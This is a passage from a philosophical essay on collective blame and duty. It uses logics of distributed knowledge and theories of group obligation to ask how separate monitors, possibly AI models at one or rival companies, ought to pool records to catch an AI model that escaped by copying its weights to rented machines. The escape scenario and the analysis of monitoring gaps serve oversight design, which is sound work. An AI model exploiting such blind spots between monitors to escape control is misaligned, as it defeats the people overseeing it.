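In one example, four servers stand in two rows of two, and one has a fault that will bring down the whole network unless somebody isolates it. Monitor A knows only the faulty server's row, monitor B knows only its column, and each can isolate one server. The faulty server is at the top left. A isolates the top right server, B isolates the bottom left, and the network goes down.

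A alone is not blamable. As far as A could tell, the fault was in the top left or the top right server, and isolating either one would have failed if the fault was in the other, unless B happened to isolate the faulty server. B could not tell whether the fault was in the top left or the bottom left, and is not blamable for the same reason. But their combined information rules out every server except the top left, the only one in both A's row and B's column. If A had isolated it, the network would have survived in the only state consistent with that information, so the pair is blamable.

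This holds even if A and B could not communicate. The agents in this kind of game all act once, simultaneously, on what they already know, and cannot send messages. Naumov and Tao excuse the car's driver because she did not know which action would work, but neither A nor B knew that either.

One could reply that A and B might have agreed in advance on a rule that requires no communication when a fault occurs. Such a rule exists for four servers. A isolates the server in the faulty row that is on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and B isolates the server in the faulty column that is off that diagonal. If the fault is on the diagonal, A isolates the faulty server; otherwise, B does.

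The reply fails on a larger grid. On a three-by-three grid, any rule gives A at most one useful server per row and B at most one per column, so together they cover at most six of the nine positions. On a ten-by-ten grid, they cover at most 20 of 100. The pair is still blamable wherever the fault is, including the positions their best rule would have missed.

Since B knows the column, A knows that together they have enough information to find the fault wherever it is. A therefore knows that the pair will be blamable if the network goes down, but doesn't know how to prevent it. If A can communicate with B, this is a good reason to do so.

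The definition also makes any coalition blamable if it contains a blamable one, so A, B and a passer-by are blamable together. Naumov and Tao accept this, arguing that people talk the same way when they blame a whole generation for the decline of American cheese.

A more serious problem appears if each of the three original monitors has a button that stops everything, including the rented machines. In state 111, nobody presses it, and the escaped model does harm. A is now individually blamable. It had seen only one ordinary rental, and four states were possible given what it knew, but pressing the button would have prevented the harm in all four. B and C are each individually blamable for the same reason.

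This happens because the definition does not require the coalition to know, or even suspect, that the outcome is coming. Naumov and Tao chose this so that a murderer is blamable for a death he does not know about. But the definition also ignores what would be lost by preventing the outcome. A could avoid blame only by stopping the company's entire operation every time an agent rented a computer. In Pacuit and colleagues' logic, A is not obliged to press the button, because at 100 the best continuations are those in which A does not press it. Taken together, the two logics would make A blamable for failing to do something that A had no obligation to do.

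One can repair this by changing the outcome to "either an escaped model does harm, or somebody stops everything when there is no hazard". A alone is not blamable for this outcome, because pressing the button would bring it about at 100 and not pressing could bring it about at 111. The three monitors together are blamable, because their combined knowledge leaves only 111 possible, and pressing is right there. However, A is still blamable if the outcome is the harm alone, so somebody has to decide which outcome to ask about. The repair also treats a needless shutdown as no better than an escape.

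### Knowing how someone else could have prevented it

The people who monitor a system often cannot stop it themselves. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) adapt their definition to such cases. Their example is the case of Prosenjit Poddar, a University of California student who killed Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969. Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he meant to buy a gun and murder her, and Moore had told the campus police. Tarasoff's parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include a warning.

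The new operator, B_C^D φ, means that φ happened and that coalition C knew how coalition D could have prevented it. More exactly, some joint action of D would have prevented φ in every state that C could not rule out. When C and D are the same coalition, this is the earlier definition of blame.

In a simplified game, the parents can take their daughter away in October or in November. The university knows that October is the dangerous month, but the parents do not. Given only what they know, the parents are not blamable for her death. But the university knows enough to identify the right action for them, so the operator holds of the university with respect to the parents.

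In the four-server example, suppose that only a technician can isolate servers, and the technician knows neither the row nor the column. A and B together knew how the technician could have saved the network, but neither knew it alone. So the pair is blamable for not warning the technician, but neither monitor is individually blamable.

Despite the operator's name, its definition does not include warnings. The game has no messages either, so the university would be equally blamable if it could not have reached the parents. The definition also doesn't require D to lack the information that C had. Poddar could have prevented the death in either month by not attacking, so by the definition both the university and the parents knew how he could have prevented it, but nobody would conclude that the parents had failed in a duty to warn him.

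Naumov and Tao describe four ways to restrict the operator to the smallest relevant coalitions, and they think the right one depends on the situation. The choice can change who is blamed. Under one version, a coalition is to blame only if no smaller part of it knew how *anybody* could have prevented the outcome. Poddar's restraint would have prevented it in every state, so even the coalition with no members counts as having known this, and the university is not to blame.

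### Plans that use everyone's information

An incident that takes days to contain is poorly modelled by a game with a single move. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) defines what it means for a group to know how to reach a goal in several steps. The group may use actions that only the whole group can perform, as when two people move a heavy couch round a corner. Its members may also act in turn, as when one mathematician proves a lemma and another uses it to prove a theorem, or separate members and subgroups may act at the same time. The group knows how to achieve φ if there is a strategy built from such actions and the group has distributed knowledge that the strategy will end with φ true.

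One of their examples involves two doctors and a patient with two complaints. Doctor 1 is sure of the first complaint but not the second, and the right treatment for the first depends on whether the patient also has the second. Doctor 2 is in the reverse position. So neither doctor knows how to cure even the complaint they are sure of. Their combined information shows that the patient has both complaints, which determines both treatments, so as a group they know how to cure the patient completely.

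This requires more of the group than Naumov and Tao's definition does. Here, a strategy assigns an action to each body of information that the group as a whole might have. After every step, what Doctor 1 does next may depend on everything Doctor 2 has observed in the meantime. The doctors act as if they compared notes before each move, although the model doesn't represent this communication. Liu and Wang mention leaders who plan their members' actions, and communication among the leaders, as directions for later work.

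In their logic, know-how is harder to combine than information. If one group has distributed knowledge of φ and another has distributed knowledge of ψ, together they have distributed knowledge of both. But if one group knows how to achieve φ and a separate group knows how to achieve ψ, together they may not know how to achieve both. One plan may take longer than the other, or the actions may conflict, as when one person opens a door that another is closing. A security team may know how to shut down the rented machines, and an investigations team may know how to preserve the evidence on them, but the shutdown might destroy the evidence.

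### Putting communication into the model

Naumov and Tao, in both papers, and Liu and Wang give sound and complete proof systems for their definitions. Soundness and completeness guarantee that the axioms fit the definition, but they are not evidence that the definition matches what people ordinarily mean by blame or know-how.

These logics help the defender of step 3 by showing that it is logically consistent for a group to be at fault when no member is, as in the four-server example. But they get this result by defining blame in terms of distributed knowledge, so anyone who rejected step 2 because the monitors had not talked will reject the definition for the same reason.

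Together, the different logics contain everything a better definition needs, but no single logic has all of it. Pacuit and colleagues' logic includes messages but not joint actions, while Naumov and Tao's includes joint actions but not messages. Liu and Wang's logic includes joint actions and many steps, but a message between members could never improve the group's strategy, because the strategy already draws on everything any member has observed.

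One could combine these parts by requiring a plan that the members could have carried out. A coalition would be blamable only if some plan would have prevented the outcome in every state the coalition could not rule out at the time of planning, with each member acting only on what that member had seen or been told. In the nine-server grid, suppose that A and B make their plan before either has seen anything. If they cannot communicate afterwards, no plan covers all nine positions, so they are not blamable. If they have a telephone, B can tell A the column and A can isolate the right server wherever it is, so they are blamable for not doing so. Naumov and Tao's definition does not distinguish the two cases.

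The stricter test is hard to apply where members cannot communicate, because one has to find out whether a silent plan exists. This is much the same as Tsitsiklis and Athans's problem of silent coordination, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently beyond the smallest cases. Where the monitors can telephone each other, the pair is to blame under the test, but the test doesn't determine which monitor should have called. Since a call from either A or B would have been enough, neither was obliged to make one in Pacuit and colleagues' logic.

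## Which groups can have a duty

In Naumov and Tao's logic, any set of agents can be to blame, even three monitors and a passer-by. Many philosophers would reject this. They argue that a duty demands action and only an agent can act. A person is an agent, and a company may be one too, but three monitors who have no way to make a decision together are not. If this agency objection is right, step 3 of the argument for a collective duty fails for these monitors. Even if they knew of the hazard as a group, the group could not have a duty.

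### Duties only for organised groups

Stephanie Collins accepts the objection in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) and addresses the gap it leaves when only a group could do what is needed and no organised group exists. In her example, people on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. No bather can have a duty to save the swimmer, since nobody can do it alone, and the bathers together can't have that duty because they are not yet an agent. Collins argues that each bather has a duty to help organise the others. The group can have a duty to save the swimmer only once they have organised.

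Her book *Group Duties* (2019) sorts groups into three kinds. A collective has a decision procedure, which turns beliefs and preferences into decisions that the members are committed to carrying out. It can be as large as a state or as small as three friends who talk until they agree where to have lunch. A coalition has a shared goal but no procedure, and a combination has neither. Only a collective can have duties as a group, and its procedure gives each member a role. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a poor swimmer, whom the group might tell to call the emergency services. Members of a coalition or combination each have only a "coordination duty", roughly a duty to take steps with the others towards what is needed, or to show willingness to do so.

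Collins thinks that a group needs a decision-making procedure to have a duty. In her view, fulfilling a duty means doing the right thing for the reasons that justify it, and this requires a decision. Suppose someone deep in conversation jerks out a hand and stops a friend from stepping in front of a bus. The movement accords with duty, but the person did not decide to make it. A group without a procedure cannot make decisions, so it can never fulfil a duty, and Collins concludes that it cannot have one.

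Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, questions both halves of this argument. He imagines Fara, who is destitute but never considers keeping a wallet left on the next seat. She fulfils her duty not to take it, but she hasn't decided anything, at least in the ordinary sense. Collins could count unconscious processes as decisions, but then groups without procedures might make decisions too. For example, one stranger on the beach starts towards the swimmer, others follow, each coordinates with her neighbours, and a chain forms. Björnsson also doubts that a group must already have a procedure to have a duty. The strangers could get one as soon as somebody made a suggestion and the rest agreed.

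He finds a different argument for Collins's conclusion more promising. Perhaps something can have an obligation only if it can respond coherently to the reasons behind the obligation. Every bather in the chain responds to the swimmer's danger, but it is less clear that the group itself does. The three monitors are further from meeting this condition than the bathers, because before they communicate, not even the individual monitors respond to the danger.

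Björnsson suggests separating basic moral duties from derived ones. Perhaps only unified moral agents can have basic duties, but a group of such agents might have a duty derived from its members' duties even if it is not unified itself. The dispute about the bathers would then be partly verbal, because Collins and Björnsson can both say that each bather must take steps towards a rescue, while disagreeing about whether this amounts to a duty of the group.

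### Duties for strangers

The classic case for group responsibility without organisation comes from Virginia Held's 1970 article on random collections of people. Five strangers in a subway car watch somebody strangle another passenger. Held concludes that they are responsible as a group for not stopping it, although they have no decision procedure, provided that what the group should do would be obvious to a reasonable person. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies this condition to passengers who failed to intervene on a train. Held adds that a random collection can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* likewise holds strangers responsible if they have practical knowledge of what they should be doing together, and treats this knowledge as more central to collective agency than organisation.

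These conditions answer the agency objection, but they give little basis for saying that the three monitors have a duty. Held's passengers can all see the attack, but nothing in the monitors' separate records makes it obvious that anyone should act, or even that there is a decision to make.

Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, also gives what people can know priority over how they are organised. She describes riding with two friends when one of them, Jane, had a bad fall. Schwenkenbecher told the other, Alice, to take care of the horses while she attended to Jane. On Collins's account, that instruction made the two a collective with a duty to help Jane, but if they had divided the work by exchanging glances, they would have been a coalition with no such duty. Schwenkenbecher doubts that a few spoken words can determine whether a group has a duty.

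In her view, people have a duty jointly when each has reason, given the evidence, to think that acting together is the best option. They do not need to form a new agent, and they do not even need to communicate if the best combination of actions is plain to all of them. In *The limits of joint duties* (2014), she denies that random groups are group agents, although their members may be able to act jointly.

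On this account, Monitor A has no joint duty with B and C, because one ordinary rental gives A no reason to think the three should act together. But a public warning that thieves were copying model weights to rented machines could give all three that reason, even before any of them shared a record.

Bill Wringe goes further than Held or Schwenkenbecher. As Aas quotes him in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), Wringe reverses the usual order of explanation, so that groups count as agents because they have obligations. Aas agrees that a set of strangers can have obligations but resists the reversal. If a supposed duty were enough to create an agent, nobody could reject the duty on the ground that no group was able to carry it out. Monitoring needs a test of whether a group can carry out a duty, because any set of monitors has distributed knowledge of something, and Wringe's reversal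 by itself gives no way to tell which of these sets have duties.

### When members may step back

Aas asks what each member would owe if the group had a duty. A member would not always owe her part. For example, a tow-truck driver need not hitch up a car if the company's owner has provided no lot to tow it to. But members are not excused simply because they are all unwilling to do their parts.

Aas's main case is the emperor Caligula's bodyguards. Suppose only the guards can remove him, no guard can do it alone, and surveillance prevents them from planning together. A guard who starts an attempt that nobody joins will suffer horribly, so no guard is obliged to start. Holly Lawford-Smith proposed that a group member may decline to act if she reasonably believes that too few others will do their part. This doesn't excuse the guards, because for all they know the others would join. Aas holds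 that a guard may decline to act if he is unsure whether the others will join but is ready to act once he becomes sure enough. A guard who would have failed to act whatever the others did is at fault, even if his uncertainty was reasonable.

From this he conjectures that a group is obliged to do something exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Its members are obliged to be ready to do their parts if they become sure enough that enough others will do theirs.
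2. If they are all ready, the group is likely enough to succeed.

The bathers on the beach therefore have no duty if sharks make going in too much to ask of them, if too few of them can swim, or if they have no common language and so cannot coordinate even when willing. Where members can remove an obstacle, however, being ready includes being ready to remove it. Aas gives the example of German army officers who might have plotted against Hitler if they had first given up a code of honour that forbade them to lie.

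Aas answers the agency objection by arguing that unorganised people can at least try to do something as a group. Suppose the bathers rush about looking for a way to reach the swimmer but fail. We would naturally say that they tried to save him. No single bather tried to save him, since each knew that she could not, and trying to help save him is different from trying to save him. So the group must have tried. Aas admits that this argument is only presumptive, because the way people ordinarily talk about such cases may be confused.

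Collins would say that lazy bathers who do nothing have each failed in a duty to organise. Aas replies that if all the others are lazy, no bather could expect to achieve anything by trying to organise them, so it is hard to see why she would be obliged to. He thinks the failure is the group's. This seems right about the beach, but condition 1 must still explain why each lazy bather should have been ready.

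Of these accounts, Aas's could require the most of a monitor that has noticed nothing unusual. Even if A suspects nothing, it could be ready to hand over its records if B and C hand over theirs. This extends his view, though, since in his own cases everyone can see the tyrant or the swimmer.

### Why a group's duty is not the sum of its members' duties

Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) argue in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* that a "group duty" is not shorthand for the duties of the members. An individualist could accept all the earlier points and still reject this claim. Tamminga and Hindriks concede to the individualist that a group is only a set of people and that a group action is only a combination of their actions.

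In this model, each agent has a list of possible actions, and a moral code gives every combination of actions a value of 1 if it is ideal and 0 otherwise. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. A group ought to bring something about if all its optimal actions guarantee it. The same definition applies to a single agent.

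Suppose Angela and Bob will save a drowning man if they both swim to him or both take a motorised dinghy, but not if they do different things.

| | Bob swims | Bob takes the dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela takes the dinghy | 0 | 1 |

For Angela, swimming is better than taking the dinghy if Bob swims, and worse if he takes the dinghy. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal, and neither guarantees a rescue. She therefore has no individual obligation to save the man, and neither does Bob. The pair's optimal actions are for both to swim or for both to take the dinghy. Either would save the man, so the pair has an obligation to save him.

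Once the two have adopted a plan, Angela has a "member obligation". If the plan is to swim, she ought to swim, even though taking the dinghy would be just as good for her individually. But two people can each do what a plan allows and still fail. If they agree that "either we both swim or we both take the dinghy", Angela may swim while Bob takes the dinghy, and the man drowns. Tamminga and Hindriks call a plan closed if every combination of the actions it permits each member is itself part of the plan. When every member follows a closed plan made up of optimal actions, the group does what it ought to do.

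Angela can work out her member obligation only by first working out what the pair ought to do, even if, as the individualist may answer, member obligations are still obligations of individuals. The pair can also meet its obligation when neither member meets theirs. This happens if the plan is to swim and both take the dinghy instead.

Schulz (2023) makes a related point about climate change in *So What's My Part?*. One person's emissions arguably make no difference, so a duty to reduce them makes sense only as a share of a collective duty. Similarly, A's rental record establishes almost nothing by itself, so the case for sending it depends on what the three records could establish together.

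Tamminga and Hindriks's result does not refute Collins, however. They use "group" for any collection of individuals, so their model assumes that a set of strangers can have obligations. The model also leaves out ignorance, because obligations in it depend on the available actions and their values, not on what anybody has observed. The result shows only that if the three monitors have a group duty, a list of their individual duties will not fully describe it.

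### Commitments that require communication

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) requires more of a group, since it studies obligations that people take on by committing themselves to one another. Its operator for joint commitment closely resembles distributed knowledge. For instance, two people can be jointly committed to both coming to a party even if neither is individually committed to both of them coming.

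Unlike distributed knowledge, a joint commitment requires earlier communication and an arrangement that includes every member. Joint commitment is therefore not monotonic, meaning that a larger group does not always inherit the commitments of its subgroups. If Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party, and only Baldo replies that he will come, then Alex and Baldo have a joint commitment but the three of them do not. Carla's silence does not commit her to staying away, as a refusal would. If each pair separately arranges to come, there are three pairwise commitments but no commitment of the whole group.

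This is a problem for any defender of step 3 who wants to infer a shared obligation directly from distributed knowledge. The three monitors have distributed knowledge, but they have no joint commitment until they communicate. They might still have a duty of another kind, since Held's passengers had made no commitment to the victim either.

### A company team with an incident lead

Suppose first that A, B and C are staff on one company's security team and report to an incident lead, who decides how to respond. On all the positions, this team can have a duty to find and stop the hazard. It is a collective in Collins's sense because its members have committed themselves to a procedure. Schwenkenbecher would reach a similar result because working together is the team's default. Aas would too, because willing members who report to one person are likely to succeed. The members also have a joint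 commitment if they have all agreed to the arrangement.

The team can fail in this duty even if everyone follows instructions, because the instructions may be flawed. For example, an instruction to report only what looks dangerous by itself has the same flaw as the bad plan on the beach.

### AI models without a shared channel

Now suppose the three monitors are AI models that one developer runs separately and that cannot communicate with each other. Whether the models can have duties at all depends on what a duty requires. The philosophers above discuss people and human organisations, so the arguments on both sides extend their accounts to AI models.

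The case for placing the duty on the developer alone starts from Collins's principle that only moral agents can have duties to act. If the models are not moral agents, they have no basic duties in Björnsson's sense, so a group duty cannot be derived from the duties of its members. Björnsson also mentions moral theories that might exclude even some organised groups. A contractualist theory, which bases morality on a possible social contract, may require a party to have a lasting existence and interests of its own, and another kind of theory may require it to aim at rational self-determination. A classifier that scores single messages has none of these, and an AI model that the developer runs for only one transcript hardly has a lasting existence. The developer, by contrast, chose what each model monitors and where its alarms go.

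Collins allows companies and states to have duties. They qualify because they have a procedure that can attend to moral considerations and produce decisions, and she counts even tacit or unconscious decisions. Björnsson proposes requiring a coherent response to reasons. An AI model that reads a transcript, recognises that an escaped copy could harm people, and alerts the staff for that reason seems to meet both standards about as well as a committee does. It would be arbitrary to demand more of the model, such as feelings, than of a company.

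The words "for that reason" matter because Collins distinguishes fulfilling a duty from merely acting in accordance with one. A model that raises the alarm only because the transcript resembles examples its trainers labelled as dangerous acts in accordance with a duty but does not fulfil it. The alert would look the same if the model did fulfil the duty, so its behaviour in one case cannot show whether it has.

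In Tamminga and Hindriks's logic, "ought" implies "can", so even if these three models can have duties, none is obliged to send its records through a channel that does not exist. Like Aas's bathers without a common language, the models would achieve nothing by being ready to act. They also fail Held's and Schwenkenbecher's conditions, because none of them has any sign that joint action is needed. Wringe might still give them a duty as a group, if they are the kind of thing that can have duties. The developer has the duty on every account, because it is an organised group with access to all the records and the power to connect the models.

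### Monitors at rival companies

Finally, suppose that A, B and C work for three competing companies. Each company is an organised group and can have duties of its own, but the three together have no shared procedure. The accounts disagree about whether the three together can have a duty, and on some accounts the answer changes if a regulator publicly warns that thieves are copying weights to rented machines.

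| Account | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | No group duty | No group duty, but each company must try to coordinate with the others |
| Held | No group duty, since no need to act is obvious | The three may be responsible together for failing to decide what to do |
| Schwenkenbecher | No joint duty | A joint duty, if each company has reason to think that acting together is best |
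| Björnsson | No derived duty, if no company yet has a duty to coordinate | Possibly a group duty derived from the companies' own duties |
| Wringe | Possibly a group duty | Possibly a group duty |
| Aas | A group duty only if the companies ought already to be ready to share, and readiness would probably lead to action | The same test, but easier to pass |
| Cignarale and Rincon Galeana | No joint commitment | No joint commitment until all three agree to one |

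The warning gives each company evidence that its own ordinary records might form part of something dangerous, but it doesn't remove the obstacles to sharing them. Customer confidentiality may be like the sharks in Aas's example, a risk so serious that nobody can ask the companies to take it. Or it may be like the officers' code of honour, an obstacle that the companies could remove by agreeing on a safe way to share. Separate agreements between each pair of companies would not produce a joint commitment of all three, and no two companies have enough records to establish the hazard.

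Employees who work across company boundaries may also face conflicting demands. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's beach cases, Angela and Bob can save a man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte can save him by dinghy. Bob belongs to one pair that ought to swim and another that ought not to. An analyst could face the same conflict if her company's team needed her to cut off the rented machines at once, while an industry group needed her to leave them running so others could trace the copy.

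It is also unclear which companies belong to the group. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, observes that a consortium's responsibility need not pass to its parts or to any larger group that contains it. In his logic, roughly, a group brings something about only if every member helps another or tries to achieve the result, which excludes the passer-by whom Naumov and Tao had to include. But we can identify members this way only after they have acted. Aas would include whoever could make a difference by being willing to help. People on a beach can see who is close enough to help, but nobody knows which companies hold the relevant records until the companies combine them. Three rivals might therefore share a duty without any of them being able to name the other two.

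## What each monitor must do, and who answers for failure

It is hard to argue that the three monitors ought to stop a hazard none of them knows about, but easier to argue that they ought to pool their records. Monitor A cannot know that the records together reveal a hazard, but if it knows what B and C watch, it can know that the combined records would settle whether there is one. That gives A a reason to ask B and C for their records before anyone knows whether a hazard exists.

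### Why a monitor should ask

In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, A is not obliged to ask, just as A is not obliged to report the rental, because A cannot rule out that asking would waste everyone's time. A duty to ask therefore has to rest on expected value. The imperfect detectors from earlier signal in 80% of hazards and 4% of harmless cases, and the prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 1,000, so once A's detector has signalled, the probability of a hazard is about 2%. A can stay silent, alert the staff at once, or ask B and C and alert the staff if at least one of them also has a signal. Among cases in which A's detector has signalled, asking leads to an alert in 96% of the hazards and about 8% of the harmless cases.

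Suppose that asking is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. Asking is then better than either silence or an immediate alert if a missed hazard is between about 9 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An escaped model may well be more than 1,000 times as bad, in which case A should alert the staff without asking, provided they would still take such alerts seriously.

The conditions for a collective obligation in *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher, 2021) also favour pooling. They include a morally significant problem that people can address together but not individually, and conscientious deliberation must lead enough of them to believe that some joint option is the best response. If the problem is an escaped model, deliberation won't lead the monitors to that belief, because none of them suspects an escape. But if the problem is that nobody can tell whether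 a model has escaped, every monitor who knows what the others watch can work out that pooling would solve it.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *How We Fail to Know*, examines how groups fail to act because of what their members do not know. She separates first-order ignorance, which concerns the facts, from higher-order ignorance, which concerns what people know or believe about those facts. Poor communication in an organisation, for example, can leave its members with partial and uneven knowledge, so they make decisions with too little information. In pluralistic ignorance, people publicly uphold a norm they privately reject, typically because each wrongly assumes the others still accept it. People may also fail to realise that they could do any good.

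The monitors may have both kinds of ignorance. None of them knows of the hazard, and A may not know that B and C hold anything relevant. Exchanging records would reveal the hazard, but A has no reason to start an exchange until somebody tells it what the others watch. Higher-order ignorance can also persist after suspicions arise. If three analysts each privately doubt an agent, and each takes the others' silence to mean that all is well, none of them will speak up.

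Epistemic obligations are obligations to do things that will or might improve what somebody knows. Schwenkenbecher suggests that they concern other people's knowledge as well as one's own, so A might have to consider what B needs to hear, even if A has no use for an answer. Schwenkenbecher also suggests that a group can hold such obligations together when no member could do the work alone. Millar, in *Shared Epistemic Responsibility*, similarly objects to considering people only in isolation, since we can work with others to do some of what our epistemic obligations require.

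These obligations determine when ignorance excuses a failure to act. Schwenkenbecher cites Gideon Rosen, who holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if the agent earlier failed to meet an epistemic obligation. She extends this to groups, so that a group's inaction is blameworthy when it results from ignorance the group had a collective obligation to prevent. Brown writes in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance* that if groups are morally responsible agents, they can plausibly have the excuse of ignorance too, as when a government says it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was.

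Pacuit and colleagues give an example in which ignorance is no excuse. Mary has a heart attack while she is a patient in St. Gibson's hospital. The hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it must be aware of her condition at all times and provide emergency treatment. Uma, the physician in their earlier example, had no obligation to treat a neighbour whose illness she did not know about. The difference is presumably that the hospital has taken Mary into its care. By their definition of obligation, a hospital that did not know of the heart attack would not have to treat it, so its wrongdoing must have been its earlier failure to monitor her.

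A developer that runs AI agents is more like the hospital than like Uma, because it chose to run them and decides what its monitors observe and where their records go. Monitor A is more like a nurse who takes only Mary's temperature. The nurse doesn't need to know about Mary's heart, but the hospital has to make sure somebody does. The comparison works less well for three rival companies. Each is responsible for its own agents, but nobody has taken responsibility for what the agents of all three do together.

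Rosen's condition also moves the question of blame back in time. If A never asked because A did not know there was anyone to ask, A's failure was due to ignorance, and A is to blame only for neglecting some earlier duty. In a company, the blame will often fall on the person who designed the monitoring and knew that the three logs went to three different places. Nobody may be to blame if no reasonable designer would have connected the three events.

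### Dividing up the work

The instruction "pool your records" is too vague to follow. Somebody has to do each of at least four tasks: report observations below the alarm threshold, ask questions, keep a channel open, and appoint an aggregator.

Each monitor must report its own observations, since only it has them. But a monitor cannot decide which of its routine observations matter, because that depends on what the others have seen. The company therefore has to list what to report, such as every rental above a certain size. The main drawback is the number of reports. In a million harmless cases, the three detectors would send about 120,000 signals, while the two-signal rule would raise only 4,672 alarms. That many signals would overwhelm a human reviewer, which might excuse a monitor from sending them, but a program could process them without much difficulty.

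A monitor has a duty to ask when it has something to ask about, which in the eight-state example means that it has seen its own event. If A has seen a rental, it should first ask whichever colleague is more likely to have seen nothing, since a single "no" settles the question. A is excused if it does not know that B and C exist, but the company may not be excused for failing to tell it.

*The Duty to Object* (2018) treats the duty to object (roughly, to speak up when one disagrees) as an imperfect duty, usually understood as one that leaves some freedom over when and how to fulfil it. It also treats the idea that groups hold this duty as promising, and links the duty to how goods, including epistemic goods, are distributed. A monitor's duty to ask might work in the same way, with more falling on monitors that have more information or authority. But this freedom is risky in a group, because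 each monitor may leave the question to another, like the neighbours in the story of Kitty Genovese. A company can avoid this by specifying which monitor must ask and about which events.

A channel needs people at both ends, so this task belongs partly to the organisation and partly to each monitor. It includes sending messages when there is nothing to report. If a monitor sends only bad news, its colleagues can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened or that the instrument is broken. In the earlier case, this was enough to stop A from knowing that pooling would settle the question. Regular messages confirming that the instrument is working and has detected nothing take very few resources, so a lack of resources is rarely a good excuse within one company. Between rivals, a channel may require a legal agreement, and one company can do little more than propose it.

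Only someone with authority over all three monitors can appoint an aggregator. In a company this is a manager, who can hardly use the expense as an excuse for not appointing one, because the company would then be collecting records that nobody combines. Three independent firms have no such manager, but if they have a joint obligation at all, each may be obliged to do some of the organising work. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, suggests that people who share an obligation may be responsible for coordinating their joint activity and for generating the group knowledge they need to fulfil it.

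### When sharing is not allowed

Privacy and confidentiality can forbid pooling even when each disclosure is harmless on its own. Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, illustrates this with a company that sells data about website users. Server a links users to user IDs, and server b links user IDs to the websites visited. Dong supposes that European data protection law lets the company sell a customer access to either server but not both, because together they would reveal which user visited which site. If p → q represents the information on server a and q → r the information on server b, the customer must not come to know p → r.

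Dong's logic has an operator for one agent sharing its knowledge with another. Only the recipient's knowledge changes, whereas in Ågotnes and Wáng's resolution every member learns everything at once. Agents share only what they know, not what they merely consider possible. Two agents who each know only p therefore learn nothing by sharing in Dong's sense, even if merging their information would also establish q and r.

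The model represents permission by marking certain pairs of states. A transfer is permissible if, afterwards, the recipient still cannot tell the actual state from at least one state paired with it. In the two-server example, the customer starts out unable to tell the actual state from two states paired with it. The information on server a would rule out one of them, and the information on server b would rule out the other. So the company may sell access to either server first, but it may not then sell access to the other.

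Two of Dong's results bear on how monitors could route their records. First, if agent a may not share information with agent c directly, a may not share it through agent b either. Second, others can still be permitted to send different information to two recipients who know exactly the same things, because permission depends on the recipient as well as the information.

Suppose that B's and C's records identify customers, and that A may see one set but not both. A has an excuse for not combining the records itself, but it can send its own record to an aggregator that is allowed to hold all three and that returns only "hazard" or "no hazard". If A has seen a rental and the answer is "no hazard", A learns that at least one of the other two events did not happen, but not which one. If the answer is "hazard", A learns that both happened, though by then the company probably wants its monitors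 to know.

Dong's operator cannot represent this arrangement because it assumes that a sender always shares everything it knows. The permissions also do not depend on how much harm a forbidden transfer would prevent. The logic therefore does not settle whether confidentiality could excuse a monitor for withholding information about an escaped model.

### When every monitor did its job

Now suppose that each monitor carried out every task on its list, and the escaped model still did harm. Recent work on who answers for such outcomes starts from the same principle as the logic of blame, that people are responsible only for what they could have prevented. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969, and Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, note that he constructed cases in which it gives the wrong answer. Logicians have nevertheless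 made it into a precise definition, along with two terms for what can go wrong:

- An agent has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if, at some point, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.
- A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no single agent is responsible in this sense.
- Diffusion of responsibility occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome.

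Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for cases in which an AI system causes harm but is not a moral agent. The gaps discussed here come from how a procedure divides decisions and can arise even if everyone involved is human.

The rule for shutting down the rented machines shows how gaps and diffusion arise. Assume the monitors have pooled their records and all know the facts, and each then votes once without seeing the other votes. The verdicts in the table follow from the definition.

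| Who can order a shutdown | Responsible if there is no shutdown and harm follows | Responsible for a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor | A, B and C | Nobody |
| Any two monitors together | Nobody | Nobody |
| All three monitors together | Nobody | A, B and C |
| One named aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator |

If any one monitor can order a shutdown, each could have prevented the harm, so all three are responsible for it. But none could have ruled out a needless shutdown, because another monitor might have ordered one. If a shutdown requires all three votes, each monitor could have blocked a needless one, so all three are responsible for it, but none could have prevented the harm alone. If it requires two votes, no single monitor can force a shutdown or block one.

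Some of these verdicts look wrong. If A alone orders a needless shutdown, most people would blame A, whatever B and C might have done. Mohsen and Naumov describe another kind of responsibility that fits this case better, "seeing to it", which an agent has when its own action makes the outcome unavoidable. In their example for the two-vote rule, three agents vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No agent could have saved the cat alone, and no single vote made its death unavoidable, but most people would hold all three responsible. They are also responsible under a "best-effort" definition, because each failed to do what was most likely to help. A gap under the counterfactual definition therefore means that nobody could have prevented the outcome alone, which anyone designing a monitoring system would want to know, but some agents may still deserve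 blame.

### Can a procedure avoid both problems?

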